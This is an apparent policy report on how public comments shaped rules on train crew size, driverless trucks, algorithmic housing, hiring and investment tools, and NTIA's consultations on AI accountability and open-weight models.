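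Judge Branch, dissenting, thought the evidence far too thin. FRA had not identified a single accident caused by having one person on board instead of two, and Canadian investigators had been unable to conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. FRA also had not linked the rise in human-error accidents to crew size. This last objection is strong because the largest railways were already running their main lines with at least two people, so the rise is weak evidence of what happens when a railway removes one of them.

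The majority replied that major rail accidents are rare and severe, so an agency should not have to wait for enough of them to produce statistics. It also pointed out that the railways had no evidence that a second crew member made trains less safe or made no difference. SMART-TD's president had made a similar point at the hearing, saying that no data showed one-person trains were any safer. With no data either way, the result depended on whether the agency had to justify acting or the railways had to justify cutting crews, and FRA effectively changed its position on this between 2019 and 2024.

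The case also shows why commenters should raise every objection in the docket. Smaller railways told the court that FRA had not explained why an established one-person operation had to be at least two years old to keep its exemption. The judges refused to consider this argument because nobody had raised it in the docket. But they did not require the agency to mention every document that commenters cited. Three commenters had referred in passing to a recommendation by accident investigators that FRA collect better data on crews, and the court said FRA's reply to their general complaint about weak evidence was enough.

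FRA's estimate of labour costs was the most awkward part of its analysis. It put the rule's total cost at $6.6 million over ten years and counted nothing for extra wages, because the large railways already used two people. In 2016 it had counted the savings that railways would lose if they could not cut crews, and Branch considered it unreasonable to leave those out of the new estimate. The majority answered that the 2016 figure for second crew members was only about $2 million after exceptions, and that the 2024 rule let railways seek approval to cut crews.

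Branch's argument is stronger on economics. If the rule keeps a second person on trains that would otherwise run with one, that person's wages are a cost, possibly a large one. If it doesn't, much of the claimed safety benefit disappears too. But the majority reasoned that the statute did not require FRA to weigh those costs.

### Federal rules for driverless trucks

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucking companies and their drivers. In a 2019 advance notice, it asked how rules written for human drivers should apply to trucks with automated driving systems. In a second notice, in 2023, it asked whether companies should have to tell the agency before running such trucks, and what standards should apply to staff who assist the trucks remotely. Neither notice proposed any rule text, so FMCSA did not have to respond to the comments.

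A proposal now on the federal regulatory agenda would cover driver licences, drug testing, inspections and vehicle equipment, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The agenda gave August 2026 as the proposal's publication date, but it had not appeared when the magazine described it. Overdrive's *DOT clearing way for driverless trucks with wiper, mirror, steering exemptions* quotes FMCSA's aims as prioritising safety, promoting innovation and recognising the difference between human drivers and automated systems. The agency said it had been collecting feedback since 2017.

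### The dispute over warning triangles

In the meantime, the hardest-fought issue has been the rule that a driver who stops a truck on a highway must set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, at prescribed distances. A truck with nobody on board can't do this. Land Line, the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), quotes the requirement that two of the devices stand about 100 feet from the truck, one in each direction.

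Waymo and the truck developer Aurora asked FMCSA for a five-year exemption that would let driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles, and FMCSA (2023) invited comments on the request that March. The law on exemptions required the agency to decide whether beacons would probably be at least as safe as triangles, regardless of the effect on drivers' jobs.

OOIDA, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, is a trade association rather than a union, but its members also stand to lose work. According to the trade site Truck Drivers US, OOIDA objected that beacons might not work well when a truck stops within 500 feet of a curve. A person can carry a triangle back around the bend to where approaching drivers will see it, but a light on the cab stays with the truck.

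FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. The request covered "other similarly situated companies" and variants of the beacons as well as the applicants' own design (FMCSA, 2024). The agency called this too broad and said the companies had not supplied enough data, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*, but it did not rule out a new application. OOIDA got the result it wanted, but the agency's stated reasons were about the scope of the request and the evidence for it, so it is unclear whether the objection about curves made any difference.

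In *Standing Up for Safety*, Aurora complained of "two years of silent review" and said it could still launch driverless trucks under the existing rules. Aurora sued in January 2025. On October 9, 2025, it announced that FMCSA had granted it relief, according to CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks*. The relief was a waiver that other driverless truck companies could also use, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025). Two weeks after the announcement, the agency still had not published the waiver in the Federal Register. Federal law requires a comment period for exemptions but not for short waivers, so drivers' groups had no formal chance to respond before the decision.

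Aurora applied for a five-year exemption in 2026. FMCSA invited comments in a notice, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*, and said that the exemption would again extend beyond Aurora. In a comment published by CDLLife, an opponent who owns three dump trucks wrote that warning triangles need no power and stay visible if a truck's electrical system fails. The owner also backed OOIDA's call for independent testing, so that the public would not have to take a company's word on safety.

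That request is more useful than a refusal, because FMCSA could impose it as a condition. But the agency went from rejecting the beacons to allowing them in less than a year, and the order of events suggests that the lawsuit and the change of administration mattered more than anything in the original docket. Trucks could already use the equipment by the time the agency invited comments again.

### California's decision on heavy trucks

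California did not allow testing or deployment of automated vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more until 2026. The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, wanted to keep that restriction. The state legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to restrict large driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, according to Safety+Health's *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*.

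The dispute then moved to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Its final rules, announced on April 28 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), allow companies to seek permits for heavy trucks. Developers must submit a safety case and may have to complete up to 500,000 test miles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Large driverless passenger vehicles remain generally prohibited, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

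One change between the draft and the final rules directly affected workers. The department had proposed requiring a special permit for both remote drivers, who can drive a vehicle from a distance, and remote assistants, who only advise it. The final rules require the permit only for remote drivers, and assistants need just an ordinary driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The change makes it easier for developers to staff their control centres, but it isn't evidence of who persuaded the department.

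FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that the driverless truck developers Aurora, PlusAI and Bot Auto welcomed the rules, while the Teamsters called them "reckless" and promised to fight them in court. The union accused the department of making policy "behind closed doors" and said the legislature should decide. The accusation of secrecy is overstated, because California agencies have to publish proposed rules, take comments and explain their response to each objection. The argument for leaving the decision to the legislature makes more sense, because legislators can treat protecting jobs as a goal in itself, and they had twice voted for restrictions.

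In its statement, the union listed "our streets, our highways and our jobs" together. But William Hall, who runs a container haulage firm at the Port of Oakland, told ABC7 in *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* (2026) that trucking companies' biggest problem was finding and keeping drivers.

### Can an agency protect a job?

The railway statute directs the government to regulate "every area of railroad safety". Its stated purpose is to promote safety and reduce accidents, and it does not mention employment. The Eleventh Circuit also noted that Congress had removed the word "appropriate" from the rule-making power. The Supreme Court had relied on that word elsewhere to make an agency consider costs.

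The same narrow statute therefore kept the railways from insisting that FRA weigh their lost savings and the unions from asking it to save conductors' jobs. If FRA had openly tried to save those jobs, the railways would have had a stronger case against the rule. They told the court that the rule was really meant to please a political constituency, but the majority dismissed the claim as "speculation and innuendo".

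Agencies can still discuss employment in their economic analysis, but doing so may not help workers. FRA's 2016 estimate counted each additional crew member's pay as a cost of the rule. On that measure, a rule that preserves more jobs looks more expensive, unless the agency can show that the extra workers prevent accidents.

Unions have to turn a claim about jobs into a claim about safety, and this works best when they can name tasks that the machine does not do. FRA listed eight safety functions of a conductor that positive train control does not perform, and the unions had testimony about several of them. That helped but did not guarantee the result, since the agency had much of the same research in 2019 and reached the opposite conclusion. Unions that made safety arguments about AV STEP, the withdrawn programme for automated cars, got no protections from it.

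An argument can be true even when the people making it stand to gain from it. Conductors want to keep their jobs, but they also know what happens when a train breaks down in a tunnel. Union Pacific may be right that walking beside a three-mile train is dangerous, even though it wants to employ fewer conductors.

A safety argument also protects a job only until the employer can show that the work is equally safe without it. Under the crew rule, a railway that proves a one-person train is as safe as a two-person one can get approval to run it, normally within 120 days. If railways build equipment that can uncouple cars at a blocked crossing and set hand brakes without human help, the testimony that supported the rule in 2024 will count for much less.

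## What did comments do to rules on algorithms that make decisions about people?

Landlords, employers and brokers use software to choose tenants, rank job applicants and prompt customers to trade. Four agencies proposed rules on such software between 2019 and 2024, and civil rights groups, employers, software vendors and financial firms sent comments. In three of the proceedings, the agency changed its text afterwards, mostly in passages that define which systems or firms the rule covers. But a court blocked the housing rule before it took effect, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) abandoned its proposal after a change of president.

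### Housing: how the algorithm defences got into the draft

Because a scoring model has no intent, people who challenge a biased one usually rely on disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, set out a three-step test in 2013. A tenant or borrower must first show that a practice causes a discriminatory effect, or predictably will. The landlord, lender or insurer must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate interest. The tenant or borrower can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

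In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Act allows such claims but stressed their limits. HUD asked in a 2018 advance notice whether its test needed to change, and received 1,923 comments. The real estate, credit and property insurance industries wanted exemptions for insurance, underwriting and risk-based pricing. Some commenters argued for a safe harbour for complicated scoring models, which would protect anyone who met set conditions from liability. Others replied that only Congress could create one.

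HUD refused insurers a safe harbour in 2016, saying it could not define the protected practices precisely enough to avoid case-by-case disputes. But HUD (2019) proposed three defences for anyone accused over an algorithmic model, and gave the request for a safe harbour as a reason.

| What the defendant would have to show | HUD's reasoning | What critics answered |
|---|---|---|
| No input stands in for a protected trait such as race, and the model predicts risk or another valid objective | The defendant can take the model apart and show that no factor causes the disparity | Inputs that look neutral separately can reveal a person's race in combination |
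| A recognised third party created or maintains the model | The user may not know what is in an industry-standard model, and suing its maker would fix the problem everywhere | Firms would buy models without testing them, and vendors would blame the users |
| A neutral third party analysed the model and found it sound | An expert can show that the model is not the cause | Reviewers need no fair housing experience, and plaintiffs would have to pay experts to rebut them |

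The industry probably had more influence at this stage than at any later one. The idea of special treatment for algorithms most likely came from commenters, since by HUD's account neither the Supreme Court's decision nor a 2017 Treasury report urging HUD to reconsider the 2013 rule called for it. The commenters may also have raised the idea in private.

### What 45,758 comments changed

HUD invited comments specifically on the algorithm defences, and said the issue was complicated. By October 2019 it had received 45,758 comments on the whole proposal, from individuals, fair housing and legal aid groups, state attorneys general, insurers, lenders, estate agents and others. HUD (2020) summarised their arguments in the preamble without naming most of the commenters, so readers cannot tell from it which groups raised which points.

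Critics said that a statistically sound model could still discriminate, for instance if its training data were biased. They also expected companies to use trade secret law to keep the inputs hidden, so a tenant could not examine a model before a judge dismissed the case. Some objected that small firms could not afford outside validation as easily as large ones. Several wanted HUD to require independent audits, testing, and publication of each model's factors and weights.

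HUD removed all three defences and added none of those duties. It said the defences would probably have been "unnecessarily broad", and that the law on algorithms was still developing, so it was too early to address algorithms more directly. It replaced the three defences with one for any practice intended to predict an outcome. The defendant would have to show that the prediction served a valid interest and that the predicted outcome had no disparate impact on a protected group compared with similar people outside it. The ABA Banking Journal explained that the defence would fail if the plaintiff identified a less discriminatory practice that achieved the same result at no materially greater cost.

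HUD described this as a "results-based approach" in line with a number of comments. Critics had asked it to look at what models produce instead of what goes into them, and HUD used their argument to write a defence that many of them disliked. The think tank New America complained in *HUD's New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination* that the replacement still covered algorithms and would make it harder for victims to bring cases.

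The preamble's example of a lender that rejects a larger share of Black applicants shows one reason to worry. HUD reasoned that if the lender were holding Black applicants to an unnecessarily strict standard, those it approved would default less often than other borrowers. If the approved Black borrowers defaulted just as often or more, the lender could argue that its model was not too strict.

That reasoning can fail because it compares averages. For example, a model might in effect accept white applicants with up to a 10 percent risk of default, but Black applicants only up to 8 percent. Suppose every approved Black borrower has a 6 percent risk, while half the approved white borrowers have a 2 percent risk and half have 9 percent, an average of 5.5 percent. Black borrowers default slightly more often, so the lender appears to have a defence. Yet it rejects a Black applicant with a 9 percent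 risk and lends to a white applicant with the same risk. A court might have avoided this result by requiring a comparison between borrowers with the same risk, since the defence referred to "similarly situated" people.

HUD also narrowed a second defence, which it had proposed for defendants whose discretion was "materially limited" by a third party such as a state legislature. Commenters pointed out that regulation limits almost everything an insurer or lender does in some way, so the defence could have covered whole industries. Under the final rule, defendants had to show that the practice was reasonably necessary to comply with a binding requirement. Some businesses wanted the defence to cover anything the law merely permitted, but HUD refused.

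HUD refused other requests from the same side. Some commenters wanted plaintiffs to produce evidence of discriminatory intent, and insurers wanted a general exemption, but HUD considered neither consistent with the law. Civil rights groups lost on the larger question of what a plaintiff must establish before a case can proceed. HUD kept most of its new test, including a requirement to plead five elements and a lighter burden on defendants, and repeatedly told critics that the Supreme Court's decision supported it. In the National Mortgage News article *HUD finalizes contentious revamp of fair lending rule with one tweak*, Jeffrey Naimon, a lawyer for financial firms, said the rule was "broadly the same" apart from the algorithm defence.

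CLPHA, which represents large public housing authorities, accused HUD of ignoring 45,000 comments from industry groups, lenders and advocates "united in their opposition". The accusation is overstated, because the preamble also records supporters, but it is right about the core of the rule.

The evidence that comments led HUD to remove the algorithm defences is fairly good. HUD specifically asked for advice on them, received detailed objections, and credited the comments when it withdrew all three. HUD might still have included the defences expecting to give them up as a concession, but that would have been an odd choice, because the people who wanted them deleted went on to sue over the rest of the rule.

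### A court, two presidents and a repeal

The rule never took effect. A federal judge in Massachusetts froze it on October 25, 2020, the day before it was due to start. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2021), a civil rights group, said in a later comment that the judge thought the plaintiffs were likely to show that the rule was arbitrary and capricious. After President Biden took office, HUD proposed restoring its three-step test from 2013, received 10,113 comments, and restored the test in its 2023 final rule. Under that test, a landlord who uses a scoring model has to justify it like any other practice.

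In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That August HUD sent the White House a draft final rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center's *Coalition Letter to HUD and OMB Opposing Weakening of Disparate Impact Rule* objected that the public had seen no proposal. HUD published one in January 2026, though nothing shows that the letter was the reason. The proposal would delete the whole disparate-impact test and leave the matter to the courts.

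HUD (2026) allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60, citing in part the number of comments it had received since 2011, many of which opposed weakening the test. It also called the repeal a "general statement of HUD's policy" that changed nobody's rights. Such statements are exempt from notice and comment, so that description could matter if opponents sue over how HUD handled their comments.

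In February, the National Fair Housing Alliance filed a joint comment opposing the rule on behalf of 174 groups (*174 National, State, and Local Organizations Demand HUD Preserves Key Rule*, 2026). The comment disputed HUD's claim that it was merely deferring to judges, because the department had already announced that it would not enforce disparate-impact claims under the Act (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026). The alliance chose its argument well, since it challenged HUD's stated reason for the rule instead of the policy behind it, and a court can check the argument against HUD's own announcements.

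HUD later reopened the comment period until October 9, 2026, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition (2026). The same notice proposed a second repeal, which would remove disparate-impact liability from HUD's rules for recipients of federal funds. This followed a Justice Department rule of December 2025 that HUD endorsed. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act even if HUD finishes repealing its rule under that law, because the Supreme Court based its 2015 decision on the Act and not on HUD's rule. They would lose HUD's version of the test and, while the present policy lasts, HUD's help in enforcing it.

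### New York City: which hiring tools count

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

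The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to define that phrase. Its first draft, in September 2022, covered employers that relied on the tool's score alone, gave the score more weight than any other criterion, or used it to overrule or modify a conclusion reached another way, including by a person.

Employers and vendors wanted a narrow, predictable test. *The New York Times* reported in May 2023 that BSA, a trade association of software companies, also objected to independent audits, arguing that the auditing profession was too young to have proper standards. Civil rights and digital rights groups wanted a broader test. They warned that employers rarely let software make the final choice, so a test based on whether the software dominated the decision would miss how these tools are ordinarily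 used, which is to help recruiters decide which candidates to look at.

The department received so many comments that it published a second draft in December 2022 and held another hearing in January. The new draft dropped the words "or modify" from the third case. If a recruiter ranked a candidate fifth, then moved her up to third after seeing a high score from the tool, the first draft would have covered that use of the tool. The second would have covered it only if the score counted for more than anything else or overruled the recruiter's conclusion.

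Vendors did not get the auditor rules they wanted. The first draft barred people involved in using or developing a tool from auditing it. The second also barred anyone who worked for the employer or vendor, or who had a financial interest in either. In the final rule of April 2023, the department changed another definition in the direction civil rights groups wanted. Earlier drafts had covered machine learning and similar techniques only if the developer refined the model by testing it in certain ways. The final rule dropped that condition, which a vendor might have used to argue that a cruder model fell outside the law.

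Comments therefore moved the definition in both directions, but the change employers won mattered more. The technical definition determines which software the rule can cover, and most modern hiring software would have met it anyway. The test of how much the software matters determines whether a particular employer has any obligations, and employers apply that test themselves. Alexandra Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the *Times* that a potential landmark law had been watered down.

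The department said it had made its changes after considering comments, but it did not answer each significant argument as a federal agency would. It appears to have removed "or modify" in response to the employers' general request, but it gave no reason for the removal that could confirm this.

### What happened when employers had to comply

Enforcement began in July 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the documents that 391 employers would have to publish if the law covered them. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

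The 373 employers without audit reports did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such tool, and others may have concluded that the law does not cover them because their recruiters have enough discretion. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from those that broke the law, so the figures are consistent with anything from full compliance to almost none. The researchers therefore called the result "null" compliance instead of non-compliance.

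The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in the two years to June 2025. That is weak evidence that companies complied, because candidates rarely know that software scored them, and the city's helpline operators misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it checked, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

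Better enforcement could uncover missing notices but not fix the definition. An inspector who finds no audit on a company's website still has to establish how much weight its recruiters give a score, and only the company has the evidence. The groups that asked for a wider test made much the same point before the rule was final.

### California: a smaller rule at a lower price

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's consumer privacy law, which also protects workers and job applicants. In November 2024 its board voted 4–1 to begin formal rulemaking on automated decision-making, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Under the proposed rules, businesses that used automated decision-making for certain purposes would have to notify people beforehand, explain on request how it had worked in their case, and in many situations let them opt out.

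Business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the agency had gone beyond its powers over privacy and into general regulation of AI. They asked it to limit the rules to decisions made with no human involved, and to exclude advertising. Privacy groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted to keep the wider scope, because a person who approves whatever the software recommends gives the applicant little protection. Unions were most concerned with software that monitors staff, allocates shifts or sets pay, and wanted workers to be told about it and to have a way to contest its results.

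The agency published a much narrower text in May 2025, took another round of comments and adopted the rules in July. California's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations, approved them in September.

| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision | Cover only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making |
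| Important decisions | Lending, housing, education, jobs, health care, insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Lending, housing, education, jobs and health care |
| Behavioural advertising | Covered | Not covered |
| Profiling of workers, students or people in public places | Covered | Not covered by the notice and opt-out duties |
| Use of personal data to train some systems | Covered | Not covered by the notice and opt-out duties |

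The first row probably matters most. A business "substantially replaces" a person if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Clicking "approve" isn't enough, so privacy groups can fairly count this as a protection against token review. But a lender can avoid the notice and opt-out duties by employing a trained reviewer with real authority, even if the reviewer agrees with the software nearly every time.

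CalMatters, a news site that covers state government, reported in May 2025 that the agency's staff expected the changes to cut the first-year cost of the automated decision rules from $834 million to $143 million. Staff also estimated that 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The agency said it made the cuts mainly to simplify compliance and reduce its cost.

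When a business group comments that a rule costs too much, the agency can require less of each firm or cover fewer firms. Covering fewer firms is far easier to draft, since deleting "behavioural advertising" removes a whole industry's objection. The cost estimate doesn't include the loss to people who are no longer protected, because being able to refuse a profile has no agreed price.

Unions kept an important part of the rules, which still cover hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and the allocation of work, although earlier versions of the state's privacy law had given workers fewer rights. But an employer can generally avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer. The final rules also contain much less than the first draft did about software that monitors workers without making decisions about them. An employer that records how fast each warehouse worker moves,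 and leaves managers to draw conclusions, may have to do a risk assessment but not offer an opt-out.

The effect of the comments is hard to separate from that of pressure outside the docket. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025, two weeks before it published the narrower text, to warn about unintended consequences and costs. A group of state legislators had already complained that the agency was exceeding its authority. The board had also begun narrowing the rules before the formal comment period opened, by raising the threshold in an informal December 2023 draft that would have covered technology that merely "facilitated" a human decision. Alastair Mactaggart, the board member who voted against starting the rulemaking, had sponsored the ballot measure that created the agency and already considered the draft too broad.

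The best explanation for the cuts is that business commenters, the governor and part of the board all wanted them. Even then, a detailed comment can matter by supplying the wording, but the docket doesn't show how far the agency would have cut the rules without it. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the automated decision rules, so there is no evidence yet on how many will use a human reviewer to avoid being covered.

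### The SEC: the proposal that investment firms wanted withdrawn

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the software that brokers and investment advisers use with their customers. For example, a trading app might learn which notifications make people trade more often, and more trading earns the firm money whether or not it helps the customer. The rule would have required firms to identify such conflicts and "eliminate, or neutralize" any that put their own interests ahead of investors'. Under existing rules, firms can often deal with a conflict by disclosing it.

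The SEC's proposal covered any analytical, technological or computational method that predicts, guides or directs investment-related behaviour or outcomes. Trade associations for brokers, fund managers and advisers objected that this could include a spreadsheet or an ordinary retirement calculator. They argued that firms already had a duty to act in their customers' interests, and that the cost of reviewing every tool would discourage useful ones. Many asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal rather than revise it. Investor advocates, including the group Better Markets, supported it, arguing that customers cannot protect themselves by reading a disclosure about a system that adapts to each of them.

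The objection to the definition was strong. A rule that treats a spreadsheet like an app that analyzes its user's weaknesses makes compliance departments spread their attention over thousands of harmless tools. This supports a narrower definition, but it does not show that disclosure is enough for the app.

Even the SEC's leadership under President Biden seems to have accepted part of the criticism. In mid-2024, the agency's regulatory agenda listed a revised proposal as the next step, instead of a final rule. The SEC never published the revision. On June 12, 2025, it withdrew the original proposal along with 13 others and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act in any of these areas. It gave no reasons specific to the software rule, so its withdrawal did not answer either side's comments.

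The commissioners' votes explain the outcome better than the comments do. The SEC had approved the proposal 3–2 in 2023, and the two members who opposed it, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, were part of the new majority in 2025. They had made their objections public before the comment period opened. The comments may have delayed the rule by persuading the earlier leadership to start again. That delay may have been decisive, since a final rule would have been harder to undo than a proposal, but only if the SEC would otherwise have finished the rule before the majority changed.

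### Why scope moves most visibly

The record supports, with some qualifications, the view that comments most visibly change definitions and scope. New York's revisions and California's cuts were mostly of this kind. In housing, the largest change was the removal of a defence, but HUD said it removed the defence because it was too broad, as commenters had argued. At the SEC, the definition was the industry's easiest target, but no text changed.

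A rule's scope is easy to bargain over. A commenter can point to a phrase, describe a harmless product that it would cover and suggest a replacement. The agency can accept the change and keep its stated aim, because it still regulates hiring tools or automated decisions, only fewer of them. The change is also usually a deletion, which the agency can more easily make without restarting the rulemaking. A request for a new duty, such as the mandatory testing that some housing commenters wanted, has none of these advantages.

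The pattern comes partly from how people look for influence. People who compare two drafts will notice that "or modify" was deleted, but they are less likely to notice that a request never reached the draft, or that HUD kept its five pleading elements largely intact after receiving 45,758 comments. Companies also lost some disputes over scope. HUD removed a defence that industry had sought, and New York tightened its rules on auditors.

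The table gives the main change in each proceeding and what became of the rule.

| Proceeding | Main change after comments | Agency's stated reason | Who had asked for it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUD, algorithm defences | Three defences removed; a broader defence for predictive practices added | Defences "unnecessarily broad"; too early to address algorithms directly | Civil rights groups and other critics sought the removal, not the replacement | Court froze the rule in 2020; HUD restored the older test in 2023 and proposed to repeal it in 2026 |
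| New York City, hiring tools | Test of the tool's role narrowed; technical definition widened; auditors made more independent | Changes followed comments, with few specific reasons | Employers on the first; civil rights groups on the other two | In force since July 2023, with few published audits |
| California, automated decisions | Limited to decisions without real human involvement; advertising and several other uses removed | Simpler and cheaper compliance | Business groups, with support from the governor | Final in 2025; businesses must comply by January 2027 |
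| SEC, predictive analytics | None | None specific to this proposal | Financial firms sought withdrawal | Withdrawn in June 2025 |

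## How did federal agencies use comments on general-purpose and frontier AI?

Railway and housing regulators could apply old statutes to automation in their industries, but no federal statute dealt specifically with general-purpose AI models when ChatGPT made them famous in late 2022. Agencies therefore asked the public for advice or used powers from defence and trade law. Some commenters' ideas appeared in an agency's report, but none of the four main proceedings from 2023 to 2025 produced a rule that stayed in force.

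### The 2023 request on AI accountability

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advises the president on communications and technology policy but has no power to regulate AI developers. In April 2023, it asked how outsiders could get reliable evidence that AI systems were legal, safe and otherwise trustworthy. NTIA promised a report but did not propose a rule in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). It asked 34 questions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), and received roughly 1,447 written comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023).

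In its blog post *Where are the good policy ideas?*, Imbue, an AI company that had also commented, classified about 1,450 comments after removing duplicates and throwaway entries. Individuals wrote 1,262 of them, and most of the rest came from 76 non-profits, 52 companies, 31 industry groups and 27 academic groups.

Companies mostly wanted self-regulation or narrow government rules. Twenty of them used the phrase "risk-based", meaning that more dangerous systems should carry more duties, and only one of the twenty, Imbue, opposed the idea. It argued that this approach favours companies because they carry out impact assessments and manage risks internally instead of facing lawsuits from people they harm. Johnson & Johnson wanted regulators to reward firms that find and fix errors instead of fining them.

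Non-profits and academics leaned towards enforceable legal standards. Scholars at Washington University's Cordell Institute warned that audits and certificates would not create real accountability without strong consumer and civil rights law. Senator Richard Durbin, writing for the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked NTIA to oppose exempting AI developers from liability. The two sides agreed on the voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Every comment that mentioned it was favourable, including those from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

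The individuals wrote about losing their jobs, AI companies using their work without permission, deepfakes, discrimination and privacy. Some feared that AI would manipulate or harm people.

NTIA published its report in March 2024. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, told reporters that the government should require independent audits, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024) reports that the agency also suggested a possible national registry of high-risk AI systems and said federal contractors should have to adopt sound AI practices.

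NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) lists ten areas of broad agreement among commenters and states that most of those positions fit the agency's recommendations. Companies could cite the risk-based tiers as a match with their comments, and non-profits could cite the outside evaluations. These matches are weak evidence that the comments influenced NTIA, because the agency had announced its focus on assurance, which includes audits, before anyone commented, and the European Union's draft AI Act already sorted systems by risk. NTIA also decided what counted as agreement. It called the positions "significant plurality (if not majority) sentiments" but gave no counts in that summary, and individuals had written 87 percent of the comments.

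Imbue complained that many of the proposals, especially from companies, did not identify the harm they were meant to prevent. The format probably encouraged this, because a company answering 34 open questions can simply endorse flexibility, while a commenter on an agency's draft text has to say which words are wrong and why.

### The 2024 request on open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own computers, adapt it and remove its safeguards. NTIA cited research in which removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 cost less than $200. The developer can't take back weights that people have already copied.

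President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told NTIA to consult the public about AI models with widely available weights and report to the president. The agency took comments from February to March 27, 2024. It asked 52 questions, including sub-questions, and counted 332 comments. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson 2025) found 326 after removing duplicates. Individuals wrote 74 percent of those, firms 9 percent, think tanks and university groups 8 percent, non-profits 5 percent and trade associations 3 percent. Most commenters supported open models, though many also described risks.

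NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) quotes dozens of the comments in its endnotes. The developers quoted there disagreed in ways that fit their business models. OpenAI, which sold access to its best models without releasing the weights, described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were misusing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines and OpenAI would never have seen them. OpenAI still thought there was room for both open-weight and closed models, and noted that it had released the weights of some of its own, such as its speech recogniser Whisper.

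Databricks, which sells tools for building on AI models, wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level". Meta, which had released the Llama models, asked NTIA to count only marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models and existing technologies. For example, if a model gives instructions for growing a pathogen that are already in library books, its marginal risk on that point is close to zero.

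Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and many others also backed the marginal-risk test. The test sensibly avoids blaming AI for what a search engine can do, but if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none may ever look dangerous enough to restrict. NTIA partly recognised this, writing that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

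Open-source advocates and some investors stressed competition. The venture capital firm a16z argued that open models give access to developers who could not otherwise afford to work with AI. The chip maker Intel made a similar argument about start-ups.

Groups concerned with safety and security emphasised that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the example of Evo, a model trained on DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on proteins from viruses that infect humans, so others may be able to add a dangerous skill that a developer kept out of an open model. The research organisation RAND suggested structured access, which lets outsiders use or study a model under controls without receiving its weights.

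Commenters disagreed about how long open models took to catch up with closed ones, which matters because that gap is the time the government has to prepare. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter regulation, estimated 18 months. Stability AI, which publishes many of its models, argued that the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten. Meta said a general estimate was impossible.

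### Monitoring without restrictions

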